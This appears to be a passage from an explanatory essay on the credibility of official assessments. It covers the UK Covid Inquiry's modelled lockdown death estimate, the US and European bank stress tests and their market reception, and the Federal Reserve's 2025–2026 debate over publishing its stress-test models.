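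Even this method cannot score Report 9's scenario of doing nothing, because its assumptions never came close to being true.

A clear warning helps only if people see it in time. A paper that Imperial College London modellers wrote for the government on 2 March 2020 now carries a warning, marked as added for publication, that its "reasonable worst case" was not a forecast of what was most likely (Imperial College London, 2020).

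### The Inquiry's 23,000 deaths

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its findings on government decisions on 20 November 2025. According to its *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), the four UK governments did "too little, too late". The inquiry rejected the criticism that they had been wrong to impose the first lockdown, because by then they had clear advice that the alternative was an unacceptable loss of life. But it also found that they might have needed a shorter lockdown, or none, if they had brought in milder restrictions earlier.

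Hallett did not accuse the modellers of manipulation. In her statement on the *Module 2 Report*, she praised SAGE for high-quality advice given at extreme speed. She blamed ministers for repeating that they were "following the science", which gave the false impression that scientists were making the decisions and led to abuse and threats against some of them.

The most quoted number in the report was that a lockdown one week earlier, on 16 March 2020, would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July, a reduction of 48%. Headlines reported this as 23,000 avoidable deaths, but the figure itself comes from a modelled scenario. It matches an estimate by Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), an Imperial College team that included Ferguson, that an earlier lockdown would have reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95% range of 15,900 to 38,400. Even if the model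 was right, an earlier lockdown could therefore have saved anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 lives. Neither the Inquiry's press release nor Hallett's statement gave that range.

The result depends on how fast infections were growing in the week before lockdown. If a lockdown has the same effect whenever it starts, the deaths that follow are roughly proportional to the number of people infected on the day it begins. A 48% reduction in deaths from locking down a week earlier therefore means that infections nearly doubled between 16 and 23 March. Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, worked backwards from the dates of deaths and concluded that infections had probably begun to fall before 23 March, after the government advised people to stay away from each other. If he is right, the legal order mattered less than the Inquiry's figure suggests.

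Carl Heneghan, an Oxford professor of evidence-based medicine, and the epidemiologist Tom Jefferson, who had testified to the WHO review committee in 2010, objected to the Inquiry's report on the day it was published. In *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* (2025), they wrote that the Inquiry had taken its premises for granted, recounted events instead of analysing them, and concluded "too little, too late" without enough justification. They also complained that it had not asked why scientific advisers accepted assumptions that proved wrong, such as that people would soon tire of restrictions.

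The Inquiry's published reasoning answers some of this criticism. It heard 166 witnesses, and its case that ministers acted late rests on more than the model, since they knew in February that up to 80% of the population might catch the virus and still made few preparations. Even if infections peaked a few days before the legal order, that would not clear the governments, because advice to keep apart would still have prevented many deaths if given a week earlier. But Heneghan and Jefferson have a point about the 23,000 figure. It depends on disputed assumptions, yet it reached the public without a range, five years after the statistics regulator had rebuked the government for showing people a projection without its assumptions.

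## Why were some bank stress tests believed and others not?

Investors have to decide whether to lend to a bank before they can see whether its stress test was right. In 2009 they took seriously an American test that found ten of the country's 19 largest banking firms short of capital. They doubted the European tests of 2010 and 2011, which nearly every bank passed, and within months governments had to rescue some of those banks.

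### How a stress test works

The supervisor first writes a scenario for how far output, house prices and other conditions would worsen over the next two or three years. She then estimates how much the bank would lose on each type of loan under that scenario and how much it would earn in the meantime. Adding the earnings to the bank's capital and subtracting the losses gives the capital it would have left. She divides that by the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which a business loan typically counts in full and a government bond often counts as zero. If the percentage is below the pass mark, the bank has a shortfall.

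Suppose a bank has lent $1,000 million to businesses and has capital of $80 million, or 8%. In the scenario it earns $50 million over two years but loses 9% of its loans, or $90 million. Its capital falls to 80 + 50 − 90 = $40 million, or 4%. If the pass mark is 5%, it needs $50 million, so it must raise another $10 million.

If the supervisor had assumed losses of 8%, the bank would have ended with exactly $50 million and passed. A difference of one percentage point in the assumed loss rate decides the result, and outsiders can't easily tell which rate is right.

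### The American test of 2009

In February 2009, five months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, investors did not know which other firms were solvent. The Federal Reserve and other supervisors began testing the 19 largest banking firms, which held two thirds of the banking system's assets. In the adverse scenario, the economy shrank by 3.3% in 2009 and house prices fell another 22%. Each firm estimated its own losses, guided by the supervisors' ranges for loss rates, such as 18% to 20% on credit cards. The supervisors then challenged these estimates and made the final ones themselves.

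*The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), from the Federal Reserve, gave the stress test results for each firm by name. In the adverse scenario, the firms would lose $599 billion over two years, including losses on 9.1% of their loans, a worse rate than American banks had suffered in any two years since 1920. Ten firms had too little capital, and almost all of the shortfall was in common equity, the ordinary shareholders' money that absorbs losses first.

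Based on their finances at the end of 2008, the ten firms needed $185 billion in capital. They had since sold businesses, converted other securities into common shares and earned more than the scenario assumed, which reduced the total to about $75 billion, including $33.9 billion for Bank of America. Citigroup's shortfall fell from $92.6 billion to $5.5 billion, mostly through a conversion it had announced in February. The Wall Street Journal soon reported that the Fed had lowered several firms' figures after they bargained with it. Because the Fed published both figures for every firm, readers could see how much each had gained from the adjustments, but not what the firms had told supervisors in private.

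Each firm had 30 days to write a plan and about six months to raise the capital. The Treasury would provide whatever private investors would not. According to the Dallas Fed (2009), the ten firms had added more than $77 billion of common equity by November. Only GMAC, a car-loan company, had to take more capital from the Treasury.

The adverse scenario assumed that unemployment would average 8.9% in 2009, but it averaged 9.3%. The scenario's severity alone therefore does not explain why investors believed the results.

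### The European tests of 2010 and 2011

The European Union ran its first test in 2009 but did not publish results for individual banks. In 2010 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), a body of national supervisors, tested 91 banks and published each bank's result. CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) reported that seven banks fell below the pass mark and needed a combined €3.5 billion. Relative to the total assets of the banks tested, the American shortfall was about 60 times larger. On the day the European results came out, the Los Angeles Times' *Seven European banks fail tests with $4.5 billion shortfall* (2010) reported concern that the test had been too easy.

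The table compares the American test with the main European ones. Firms could reduce their shortfalls by raising capital during a test, so the table gives the shortfalls before and after they did.

| Test | Firms tested | Short before new capital | Short after new capital | Shared money for failing banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2009 | 19 | 10 firms, $185 billion | 10 firms, $75 billion | US Treasury |
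| EU, 2010 | 91 | not given | 7 banks, €3.5 billion | none |
| EU, 2011 | 90 | 20 banks, €26.8 billion | 8 banks, €2.5 billion | none |
| European Central Bank, 2014 | 130 | 25 banks, €25 billion | 13 banks, €9.5 billion | rescue fund that lends to governments |

Eight banks failed the 2011 EU stress test, but the results would have looked much worse without the capital that banks had recently raised. According to the European Banking Authority's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011), banks raised about €50 billion in the first four months of that year, partly to prepare for the test. This suggests that a stress test can lead banks to raise capital even when people doubt its results.

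National supervisors had a large role in both tests. In 2010 they were responsible for carrying out the test, and most of the big cross-border banks calculated their losses with their own models. A supervisor whose bank failed would have had to explain why it had let the problem grow, and its government might have had to pay. By 2011 a new EU agency, the European Banking Authority, had replaced CEBS, but it did not write the scenarios or calculate the results, and it had no direct access to the banks. The European Court of Auditors' *European banking supervision taking shape* (2014) reports that only 15 people, ten of them on loan from national authorities, reviewed the data for 91 banks in four months. One bank disputed the definition of capital and refused to let the agency publish its result.

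The treatment of government bonds did more damage. In 2010 investors mainly feared that Greece or another government would default. CEBS marked down Greek bonds by 23.1%, Irish bonds by 12.8% and German ones by 4.7%, but only in the trading book, the part of a bank's holdings that it means to sell soon. Banks kept most of their government bonds outside it. Suppose the bank in the example above also held $100 million of Greek bonds, with $10 million in its trading book. The markdown would cost it $2.3 million, but applying the markdown to all the bonds would cost it $23.1 million, more than half of its remaining $40 million of capital.

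In 2011 the European Banking Authority's stress test also made banks set aside money against the government bonds they meant to keep. It still left out a default, and the authority explained that the EU was committed to preventing one. An EU body could hardly publish a scenario in which a member government defaulted without suggesting that one might, but this also gave investors a good reason to discount the results. In March 2012 private investors gave up more than half the face value of their Greek bonds.

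### Ireland and Dexia

Five Spanish savings banks, one German bank and one Greek bank failed the 2010 test, but no Irish bank did, according to *EU bank stress tests*, published by the Bank for International Settlements. Four months later the Irish government asked the EU and the International Monetary Fund for a rescue, largely because of the cost of supporting its banks. The following March, Ireland's central bank ran a much tougher test and concluded that four banks needed €24 billion. The European Banking Authority later reported that, without new capital, the Irish banks in its 2011 test would have ended the adverse scenario with a capital ratio of −0.1%, meaning that losses would have consumed all their capital.

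The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the 2011 test easily, ranking 13th of the 91 banks. The National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update* put its capital at 12.1%, falling to 10.4% in the adverse scenario, against a pass mark of 5%. The results came out on 15 July. The Inquirer's *Belgium, France rescue eurozone debt crisis victim Dexia* reports that on 10 October Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to break Dexia up and guarantee up to €90 billion of its funding, and that Belgium paid €4 billion for Dexia's Belgian retail business.

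The European Commission blamed Dexia's problems on the deterioration in government bond markets since July, according to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011). Those markets had worsened, but investors had wanted the test to cover that danger. The test also measured only capital. Dexia had financed long-term loans and bonds with short-term borrowing, and when lenders stopped renewing that borrowing, its 12% capital ratio did not help it repay them.

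### Repairing the tests

After Dexia, European leaders accepted the criticism about bonds. Banks had to build a buffer that reflected the market price of their government bonds and raise their capital ratios to 9% by June 2012, according to the National Bank of Belgium's *Capital buffer exercise 2011* (2011). The European Court of Auditors says the exercise added more than €200 billion of capital and helped restore confidence, and cites the later rise in bank shares as evidence. That evidence is weak because in 2012 the European Central Bank (ECB) also promised to buy the bonds of troubled governments if necessary, which would have lifted bank shares anyway.

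In 2014 the ECB was about to take over supervision of the eurozone's largest banks and wanted to know what condition they were in. Inspectors first examined samples of the banks' loans to see whether the banks had valued them honestly, which the 2011 test had largely assumed. They reduced the stated value of the banks' assets by €48 billion and then ran a stress test from the corrected figures. The initial capital shortfall was €25 billion, about the same as in 2011. Banks had raised a great deal of capital in between, so a shortfall of that size suggests that the 2014 examination was stricter.

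The ECB's scenario still left out deflation, even though prices in the eurozone were barely rising and falling prices make debts harder to repay. The ECB's vice-president, Vítor Constâncio, said the bank did not expect deflation. By December prices were lower than a year before. As with government default in 2011, the assessor had left out an outcome that it was officially committed to preventing.

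Later European tests drew similar complaints. In 2019 EU auditors judged that the shocks in the 2018 test were milder than those of the 2008 crisis and that the European Banking Authority still relied heavily on national supervisors, according to EUbusiness' *EU bank stress test too feeble*.

### What share prices can reveal

Researchers use event studies to find out whether test results gave investors new information. They estimate how much a bank's shares would normally have moved that day, given the market's movement, and treat the difference between the actual and expected movement, called the abnormal return, as the reaction to the news. If a bank's shares usually move 1.5% when the market moves 1%, but rise 5% on a day when the market rises 1%, the abnormal return is 3.5%. Some studies also use credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a bank's default. The cost of this insurance,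 called the spread, falls when investors think lenders are less likely to lose money.

*The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010) compares nine American banks that the 2009 stress test found short of capital with nine that it did not. Neither group's shares reacted much when the government announced the test or published its method. But in late February, more than two months before the results, the weaker banks' shares jumped and the cost of insuring their debt fell sharply. In those few days the Treasury explained how it would supply capital, and Fed chairman Ben Bernanke told Congress that he saw no reason to nationalise banks.

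The February jump was a reaction to the government's promise, since the test had no results yet. When the results came out in May, the weaker banks' shares rose again on average, but banks with larger shortfalls than investors appeared to expect did worse. Peristiani and colleagues concluded that investors had already worked out which banks were weak but not how weak. They later published this conclusion in a peer-reviewed journal as *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014).

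Later tests moved markets less consistently. Candelon and Sy (2015), in *How Did Markets React to Stress Tests?*, compared the American and EU-wide tests from 2009 to 2013. Investors reacted very positively to the 2009 American test and less so to each later American test. Among the European tests, only the one in 2011 drew a significant negative reaction. They suggest that how supervisors govern a test can matter more to investors than its pass mark or the amount of data published, but they compared too few tests to establish this. Durrani, Ongena and Ponte Marques (2022), in *The Certification Role of the EU-Wide Stress Testing Exercises*, found that European results from 2014 to 2021 helped investors tell good banks from bad ones. *Regulatory stress testing and bank performance* covers twelve tests from 2010 to 2018 and reports an average abnormal gain of 0.5% for banks that passed. Heitz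 and Wheeler describe the literature as mixed.

A market reaction to a stress test shows that investors learned something and believed it enough to trade on it, but not that the figures were right, or even that investors were reacting to them. Shareholders gain from the promise of a generous rescue whether or not the test was honest, and a pass may allow a bank to pay higher dividends. Guerrieri and Modugno (2021) used several kinds of asset price to separate news about dividends from news about banks' strength, and found that investors valued both.

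The absence of a price reaction is just as ambiguous. If half the banks rise by 3% and half fall by 3%, the average change is zero although every price moved. Investors may also have guessed the results in advance, in which case the test was accurate but added no new information, or they may have ignored the results. The 2011 fall in prices could mean that investors rejected the test, believed the bad news in it, or were reacting to bad news about government debt that week.

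### The backstop argument

The February jump may have had more to do with the money behind the test than with the test itself. Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon (2017) argue in *Runs versus Lemons* that a government can safely reveal which banks are weak only if it has a backstop, meaning money committed in advance to deal with them.

Their argument begins with the harm done when lenders can't tell strong banks from weak ones. In their model, suppose every bank could borrow 100 for a project that succeeds 80% of the time and is worth 110 on average. A strong bank repays whatever happens, but a weak one repays only if the project succeeds. If 90% of banks are strong, lenders are repaid 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 98% of the time, so they break even by asking for 100 / 0.98, or about 102. Strong banks accept that and invest. If only 40% are strong, the chance of repayment falls to 88% and lenders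 must ask for about 114. A strong bank won't pay 114 for a project worth 110, so it stops borrowing, and worthwhile projects go unfunded.

A stress test that reveals which banks are strong lets lenders offer those banks a fair price. But it also exposes the weak banks, whose depositors may rush to withdraw. A bank that has to sell its assets in a hurry gets less for them and loses its chance to invest. The government can prevent such a run by guaranteeing the deposits, if it can afford to.

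A government that cannot afford the guarantee therefore has a reason to choose a vaguer test, which exposes fewer weak banks. In the model, governments with stronger finances choose more revealing tests. They may even spend less on average, but only if runs are rare but costly and the government is averse to risk. A revealing test restarts lending and usually causes no run that the government has to stop, whereas a poorer government that chooses a vague test has to subsidise lending.

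The model explains why a poor government might run an uninformative test, but not why anyone would accuse it of dishonesty. The government in the model hides nothing, because investors know as much as it does about the banking system as a whole and know how precise the test is. To explain the accusation, we must also assume that readers know the assessor cannot afford failures and so discount its good news. Morris's adviser faced the same problem when her listener suspected her motives. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues also cite a model in which a government that privately knows the state of its banks reveals less in bad times, and investors expect it to.

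Suppose investors think a bank is equally likely to be sound or unsound. A supervisor with a backstop passes every sound bank and 10% of the unsound ones. After a pass, the chance that the bank is sound is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) = 91%. A supervisor who fears failures passes every sound bank and 90% of the unsound ones, so the chance is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.45) = 53%. Investors learn little from the second supervisor's pass, even if the bank is healthy and nobody altered its figures.

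### Other explanations

More detailed disclosure is a weak alternative explanation. The Americans published results for each firm, but so did the Europeans in 2010, along with each bank's holdings of government bonds. In 2011 the European Banking Authority published even more detail, which investors used to make their own calculations. The Fed did not release its full models, and banks later challenged that secrecy.

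The economic recovery is a stronger explanation for why the American test was believed. The American recession ended in June 2009, a month after the results, whereas Europe's debt crisis deepened after both of its tests. Nobody knows how the American test would be judged if the recession had lasted two more years. The recovery is less able to explain how investors reacted to the government backstop in late February, because that reaction took place over a few days when the economy was still shrinking fast. But the reaction shows only that the backstop mattered to investors, not that they would have doubted the May results without it.

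A single supervisor may also matter as much as a financial backstop. The Fed and its partner agencies made the final loss estimates for all 19 firms, while Europe left much of the work to national authorities. Europe had neither a backstop nor a central supervisor in 2010 and 2011 and had both by 2014, so comparing these tests cannot separate their effects.

Comparing tests of the same country's banks helps a little. Spain's Bankia passed the 2011 European test with a capital ratio of 5.4%, then asked for €19 billion in May 2012. In June the eurozone offered Spain up to €100 billion for its banks, and in September a test of 14 Spanish banking groups put their needs at close to €60 billion. The previous year's test had found a shortfall of €2.5 billion across all of Europe. Ireland's tough test in March 2011 also followed a rescue programme that set aside money for its banks. In both countries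 the severe result came after rescue money was made available, as the backstop argument predicts. But the banks' condition had also worsened and outside consultants had taken part, so these cases don't isolate the effect of the money either.

Other cases fit less well. Some governments had funds ready for their banks before the 2010 results, according to the BIS, but the test was still weak. Perhaps a promise from a government whose own bonds are in doubt is worth little, though this does not apply to Germany. In 2013, Slovenia paid about €2.4 billion into its two largest banks after a strict outside review, without a European rescue programme. Neither bank had shown a shortfall in 2011.

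The evidence supports the view that a financial backstop for banks makes an honest stress test easier to run and a favourable result easier to believe, though it does not show that a backstop is enough on its own. The European Banking Authority accepted a version of this argument in its reply to the auditors, which, as FIRSTonline reported, blamed the system's weaknesses on the lack of integrated supervision and a common safety net. That explanation is convenient for the agency, but the auditors, who had no reason to excuse it, also contrasted the missing European backstop with the American one.

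### The failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic, each with more than $100 billion in assets, failed between March and May 2023. None had taken the Fed's stress test. Congress had raised the size threshold for annual tests in 2018, and the Fed relaxed its own rules the next year, so Silicon Valley Bank's parent company was not due for its first test until 2024. The other two had no parent company of the kind the Fed tests.

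Silicon Valley Bank had put its customers' deposits into long-term bonds, whose prices fell as the Fed raised interest rates. At the end of 2022, it had losses of about $15 billion on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its equity capital. Accounting rules let it carry those bonds at cost, so the losses did not appear in its capital ratio. The European stress test of 2010 had similarly not marked most government bonds down to market prices. When customers noticed Silicon Valley Bank's losses, they withdrew $42 billion in a day.

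The test might not have caught this even if the bank had taken it. The Fed's main scenario for 2022 combined a severe recession with very low interest rates, which would have raised the value of the bank's bonds. Like the European tests that Dexia passed, the Fed's test also measured capital, not whether a bank could survive a run. The failures show that a bank can be outside the test, or fail from a risk that the scenario leaves out, and that the public has little chance of knowing either in advance. They don't show that the Fed had misjudged the banks it did test.

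The government ended the first wave of withdrawals by guaranteeing every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature and lending to other banks against their bonds at face value. It did so without publishing a new test of any bank's capital, and First Republic still failed seven weeks later.

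## Does publishing the method protect a test or weaken it?

The Fed ran bank stress tests for 16 years before it published its full models. While a model is secret, a supervisor can change it after seeing the first results and nobody outside will know. A bank that thinks the supervisor has overestimated its losses can't say where the mistake is. Publishing the model solves both problems, but a bank that knows how the supervisor calculates losses can shrink the estimate without making itself any safer.

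Suppose a supervisor assumes that every commercial property loan will lose 6% in a recession. A bank knows from its own records that its warehouse loans would lose 2% and its office loans 10%. If it has lent $50 million on each, it would lose $6 million, just as the supervisor estimates. But office loans pay more interest because they are riskier, so a bank that has read the formula has a reason to "game the test", as supervisors call it, by selling the warehouse loans and lending the whole $100 million on offices. The bank would then lose $10 million in a recession, but the supervisor would still estimate a loss of $6 million.

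Publication could also lead to a better formula, if somebody points out that the current one treats offices and warehouses alike. Warehouse lenders will object because the formula exaggerates their losses, but office lenders will keep quiet. A supervisor who corrects only the errors that banks report would cut the warehouse figure to 2% and leave offices at 6%, and banks would need less capital overall.

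### The banks' case against secrecy

Secrecy mattered more to banks after 2020, when the Fed began using the results to set each large bank's capital requirement. On top of the minimum that applies to every bank, a tested bank must hold a "stress capital buffer". The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) defines it as the fall in the bank's capital ratio during the test plus a year of planned dividends. If a bank's ratio falls from 12% to 9% and it plans dividends worth 0.6% of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 3.6%. The buffer is at least 2.5%. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, each percentage point of buffer is $10 billion of shareholders' money.

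The buffers changed a lot between tests. Goldman Sachs's fell from 6.2% after the 2024 test to 3.4% after the 2025 test. A change like that can come from the bank's own holdings, the scenario or the Fed's models, and outsiders could not easily tell which. Banks complained that the opaque models made their requirements volatile and sometimes unjustifiably high (Hintze 2026, *Fed's Stress-Test Transparency Proposals Seen as 'Step in the Right Direction'*).

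The banks also made the legal argument that a formula that determines how much capital they must hold is effectively a rule. American agencies normally have to publish a draft rule and consider the public's comments before it takes effect. On 23 December 2024 the Fed announced that it would open its models and scenarios to comment. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, sued the next day anyway, along with the American Bankers Association, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and others.

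Banks want lower capital requirements and would probably have been less keen on openness if they had expected it to raise those requirements, but that does not make the legal argument wrong. Michelle Bowman, who became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in June 2025, said that capital requirements should not be "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny" (Federal Reserve (2025)). She also said that the Fed was acting to avoid litigation, and regretted that it had taken a lawsuit to make it act.

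Volatility is a separate complaint, though, and the Fed could have reduced it without publishing anything. In April 2025 it proposed to base each buffer on the average of a bank's last two results. For results x₁, x₂ and x₃ in three successive years, that average changes by (x₃ − x₁)/2. If the years are unrelated, x₃ is typically as far from x₁ as from x₂, so the average moves about half as much as the single result.

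### Barr's dissent

On 24 October 2025 the Fed published its models and asked for comments on them and on the scenarios for the 2026 test. It proposed to publish the models and consult on the scenarios every year, and to consult on any material change to the models. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who had led supervision until early that year, voted against the package.

Barr (2025) gave ten objections in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. He expected banks to move into assets whose risks the models underestimate, like the offices above, and to buy temporary hedges that reduce losses in the test but would be hard to keep in a real crisis. If many banks crowded into the same assets, one wrong number in the Fed's models could become a weakness of the whole system. Banks might also neglect their own risk models and manage to the Fed's, which he called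 a "model monoculture". He thought commenters would attack whatever raised their capital requirements and ignore whatever lowered them, a "one-way ratchet".

Barr also worried that if the Fed had to take each change through public review, its models would fall behind the banks' new products. He doubted that the staff had time to publish everything, answer the comments and still run the test each year. And the Fed cannot "un-disclose" a model if the comments show that releasing it was a mistake.

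Barr said that if the Fed had used its proposed models of credit, market and operational risk in 2024 or 2025, banks' projected capital ratios would have been about one percentage point higher, a difference worth about $115 billion. The Fed estimated that the whole package would not significantly change capital requirements, because a new model of banks' revenue would largely offset the other changes. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model relies on the industry's own estimates, which banks could make more optimistic. His objection is to softer models rather than to publication, since the Fed could also have softened secret models, and outsiders would have found it much harder to see where.

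Randal Quarles, who supported disclosure as the Fed's vice chair for supervision from 2017 to 2021, conceded in 2018 that some firms would make trades purely to look better in the test, but thought examiners could catch them by watching changes in their portfolios. His argument assumes that examiners will act against a bank whose trades are legal. Barr thought the banks already knew plenty about the test, and that what they called transparency amounted to "handing out the questions to the test in advance".

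Even while the Federal Reserve kept its models secret, its stress test results were not very hard to predict. Glasserman and Tangirala (2016), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, found that banks' projected losses in the 2013 and 2014 tests were almost perfectly correlated, so a bank with high projected losses one year could expect them again the next. Banks would still learn more from published models, which would let them calculate their results for any portfolio they were thinking of buying.

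### Five comments

The 2026 scenarios were the first the Fed had opened to comment, and they drew five responses, according to the Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026). Six financial trade groups, including two that had sued, sent a joint response. Another came from Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. An anonymous member of the public asked why the deadline was so short, and another commenter called the consultation logical and welcome.

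The trade groups praised the Fed for publishing the scenarios but called parts of the severe scenario implausible and objected to how much discretion the Fed still had. Better Markets' *Request for Comment on Scenarios for the Board's 2026 Supervisory Stress Test* (2025) opposed consulting the public on the scenarios at all. It argued that each bank would object to anything that increased its own losses, that the scenarios would become predictable repeats of past recessions, and that publishing every step of the design would give banks more to sue over.

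The Fed made few concessions on the economic scenario. Unemployment still peaks at 10%. After the Fed updated its data, the fall in share prices grew from 54% to 58% and the fall in house prices from 29% to 30%. One commenter wanted the gap between interest rates on medium-grade company bonds and government bonds to peak at 4.8 percentage points, but the Fed kept it at 5.7. So the first consultation did not weaken the scenario, although one round is little evidence of what ten years of lobbying would do.

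Publishing the model did turn up mistakes. One commenter tried to reproduce the scenario's fall in GDP and got about 4.1% from the published model, while the Fed had 4.8%. The Fed replied that its documentation had left out how it projected two inputs, the economy's potential output and the natural rate of unemployment, and it published the missing part. Another comment pointed out a plus sign in a published equation that should have been a minus. The Fed said that the error was only in the document and that the program behind the scenarios had the right sign. These findings are small, but nobody outside the Fed could have made them while the model was secret. Somebody checking for manipulation would also look for unexplained gaps between a model and its published result.

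### What the Fed adopted

On 4 February 2026 the Fed adopted the final scenarios and voted to keep the banks' existing buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took account of public comments (Federal Reserve (2026)).

Lisa Cook, another governor, supported the freeze because of a flaw in the timing. The Fed had published its draft scenario in October, but the test used the banks' balance sheets from 31 December, so they had two months to rearrange their holdings to suit the scenario. She called this "a window to change their answers to score better" (Cook 2026, *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*). With the buffers frozen, a better score would not lower a bank's requirement that year.

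Barr dissented again. He wanted the Fed to base the buffers on current results instead of outdated ones, and said it had made its models milder without also making changes that would have kept the test realistic (Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*). Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reported that the banks' capital fell by less in the June results than in any test since 2020. That fits Barr's warning, but healthier banks or a milder scenario would have had the same effect, and the Fed described the models as largely unchanged from the year before.

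The Fed adopted the reform on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, with Barr voting against (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The final rules closely follow the proposals, according to the Chinese financial journalist 鲍 (*美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). The Fed will take comments every year on the scenarios and on material changes to its models. Banks with large trading businesses will face two sudden market shocks instead of one, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss. Averaging will start in 2028 so that it uses only models that have been through public comment.

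The Fed expects these changes to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half, with no material effect on the overall level of capital. Averaging alone would reduce the swings by roughly that much if the years were unrelated. Nobody can yet say whether banks will game the published models, because no bank has had a buffer set by them.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

An earlier American regulator did publish its stress test model, and the companies it tested later collapsed. The companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee investors against default. In 1992 Congress told their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to use a stress test to set part of their capital requirements. OFHEO finished the rule, which contained the whole model, in 2001 and began enforcing it the next year. The test simulated ten bad years,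 with mortgage losses based on those in four southern states in the early 1980s.

Both companies still met the test's requirement in mid-2008. In September the government took control of them, and by 2012 the Treasury had put in $187.5 billion.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, examined the part of the model that predicts how many people with 30-year fixed-rate mortgages will default. OFHEO had estimated its parameters, which set how much a small down payment or a fall in house prices raises the predicted risk, from old loans and never updated them. By the mid-2000s lenders were making loans that were riskier than older ones that looked similar on paper. Frame and colleagues found that the model predicted far too few defaults on these loans, and that re-estimating it with newer data would have raised the prediction. The house price path in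 the rule was also too mild, so updating the parameters alone would not have fixed the test.

This case supports Barr's fear that published models go stale. OFHEO had taken nine years to produce its rule, and changing the model would have meant another round of rule-making. But a secret model would also go stale if nobody updated it, and a regulator can publish new parameters every year. The Fed mentioned that it could write its models into its regulations, as OFHEO had, but proposed publishing new documentation every year instead. The case also doesn't show that the two companies gamed the model. They had every opportunity to, but the stale parameters would have made it predict too few defaults even if they had never tried.

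Publication also did not bring the scrutiny that its supporters hope for. In 2002 Fannie Mae published a paper by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag, who estimated that the probability of a shock as severe as the test's was less than one in 500,000. Outsiders could read the whole rule, but the best-known economists to write about it reassured people. Publication did let Frame and colleagues rebuild the model seven years after the collapse and find out what had gone wrong.

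### When secrecy helps

Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, ask when a supervisor should reveal her model to banks. They agree that revealing it leads banks to game the test. But secrecy also has a drawback, because a bank that does not know what will make it fail the test may avoid loans that would be good for the economy.

A small example with invented numbers shows both effects. A bank is considering a type of loan that the supervisor's model may treat leniently or harshly. If it lends and passes the test it gains 1, and if it lends and fails it loses 4, because it has to raise capital in a hurry. With a probability q of passing, lending is worthwhile when

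q − 4(1 − q) > 0, or q > 80%

If the bank thinks its chance is 70%, it makes none of these loans, good or bad. If the supervisor publishes the model and the model is lenient, the bank will make as many of them as it can, including some it knows are worse than the model assumes.

The supervisor can restore the useful lending without revealing anything by making the test easier. If she lowers the pass mark until the bank has an 85% chance of passing, the bank will lend. Leitner and Williams show that some disclosure may still be better, for example when banks have a strong appetite for risk. Suppose the bank gains 3 instead of 1 from lending and passing. It will then lend whenever its chance of passing is above 57%, so secrecy no longer stops it, and at 70% it will fail three times in ten. Telling the bank when the model is harsh would at least prevent those loans. Disclosure is also more attractive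 when a bank that runs short of capital does little damage, because gaming the test then harms society less.

The best policy can be to reveal only part of the model. Suppose the supervisor's loss rate for these loans is equally likely to be 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%, and the bank passes if the rate is 7% or less. The supervisor announces only whether the rate is 8% or less. If it is, the bank has a 7 in 8 chance of passing, so it lends, but it doesn't know the exact rate and so can't work out how many loans it could make and still pass. Leitner and Williams prove that a cutoff like this is the best policy among those in which a more lenient model never leads to a more discouraging announcement.

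How this applies to the Fed depends on how much useful lending the secrecy prevented, and nobody seems to have measured that. Alla Gil, who runs the risk-modelling company Straterix, told Hintze that years of conservative tests had led banks to lend less to smaller and riskier companies, and that private funds had taken the banks' place. But the tests' severity could explain that shift as easily as their secrecy.

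The theory also assumes that the supervisor is honest and that nobody suspects her of adjusting the model to help or punish a particular bank. Under these assumptions, secrecy discourages some good lending but doesn't damage her credibility. If investors or voters do suspect her, as they suspected the European supervisors in 2011, disclosure is more valuable than the theory implies.

### Between secrecy and full disclosure

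A supervisor can publish the method but hold back the scenario until it is too late for banks to adjust. The Fed long came close to this under rules that had it release each scenario by mid-February, after the 31 December date of the balance sheets, though it described its models only in part. Holding back the scenario stops a bank from adjusting its balance sheet to suit, say, a fall in interest rates. It does not protect against a flaw in the model, since a formula that treats offices and warehouses alike will do so in every scenario.

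The Fed's October 2025 proposal suggested a way to consult on the scenario without giving banks time to prepare. If the test used balance sheets from 30 September and the draft scenario came out in October, banks could comment on the draft but could no longer change the portfolio being tested. They could still adjust their holdings before that date to suit the published models and any parts of next year's scenario they could guess.

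Another option is to publish the method after the test, as examination boards do with old papers. The assessor can publish a cryptographic hash of the method beforehand, so that others can later check that officials didn't change it after seeing the results. However, a bank can then contest an error only after the test. Publishing after use also works only if the next test is different. Exam boards write new questions every year, but the Fed reuses most of its models, so publishing last year's models reveals much of this year's.

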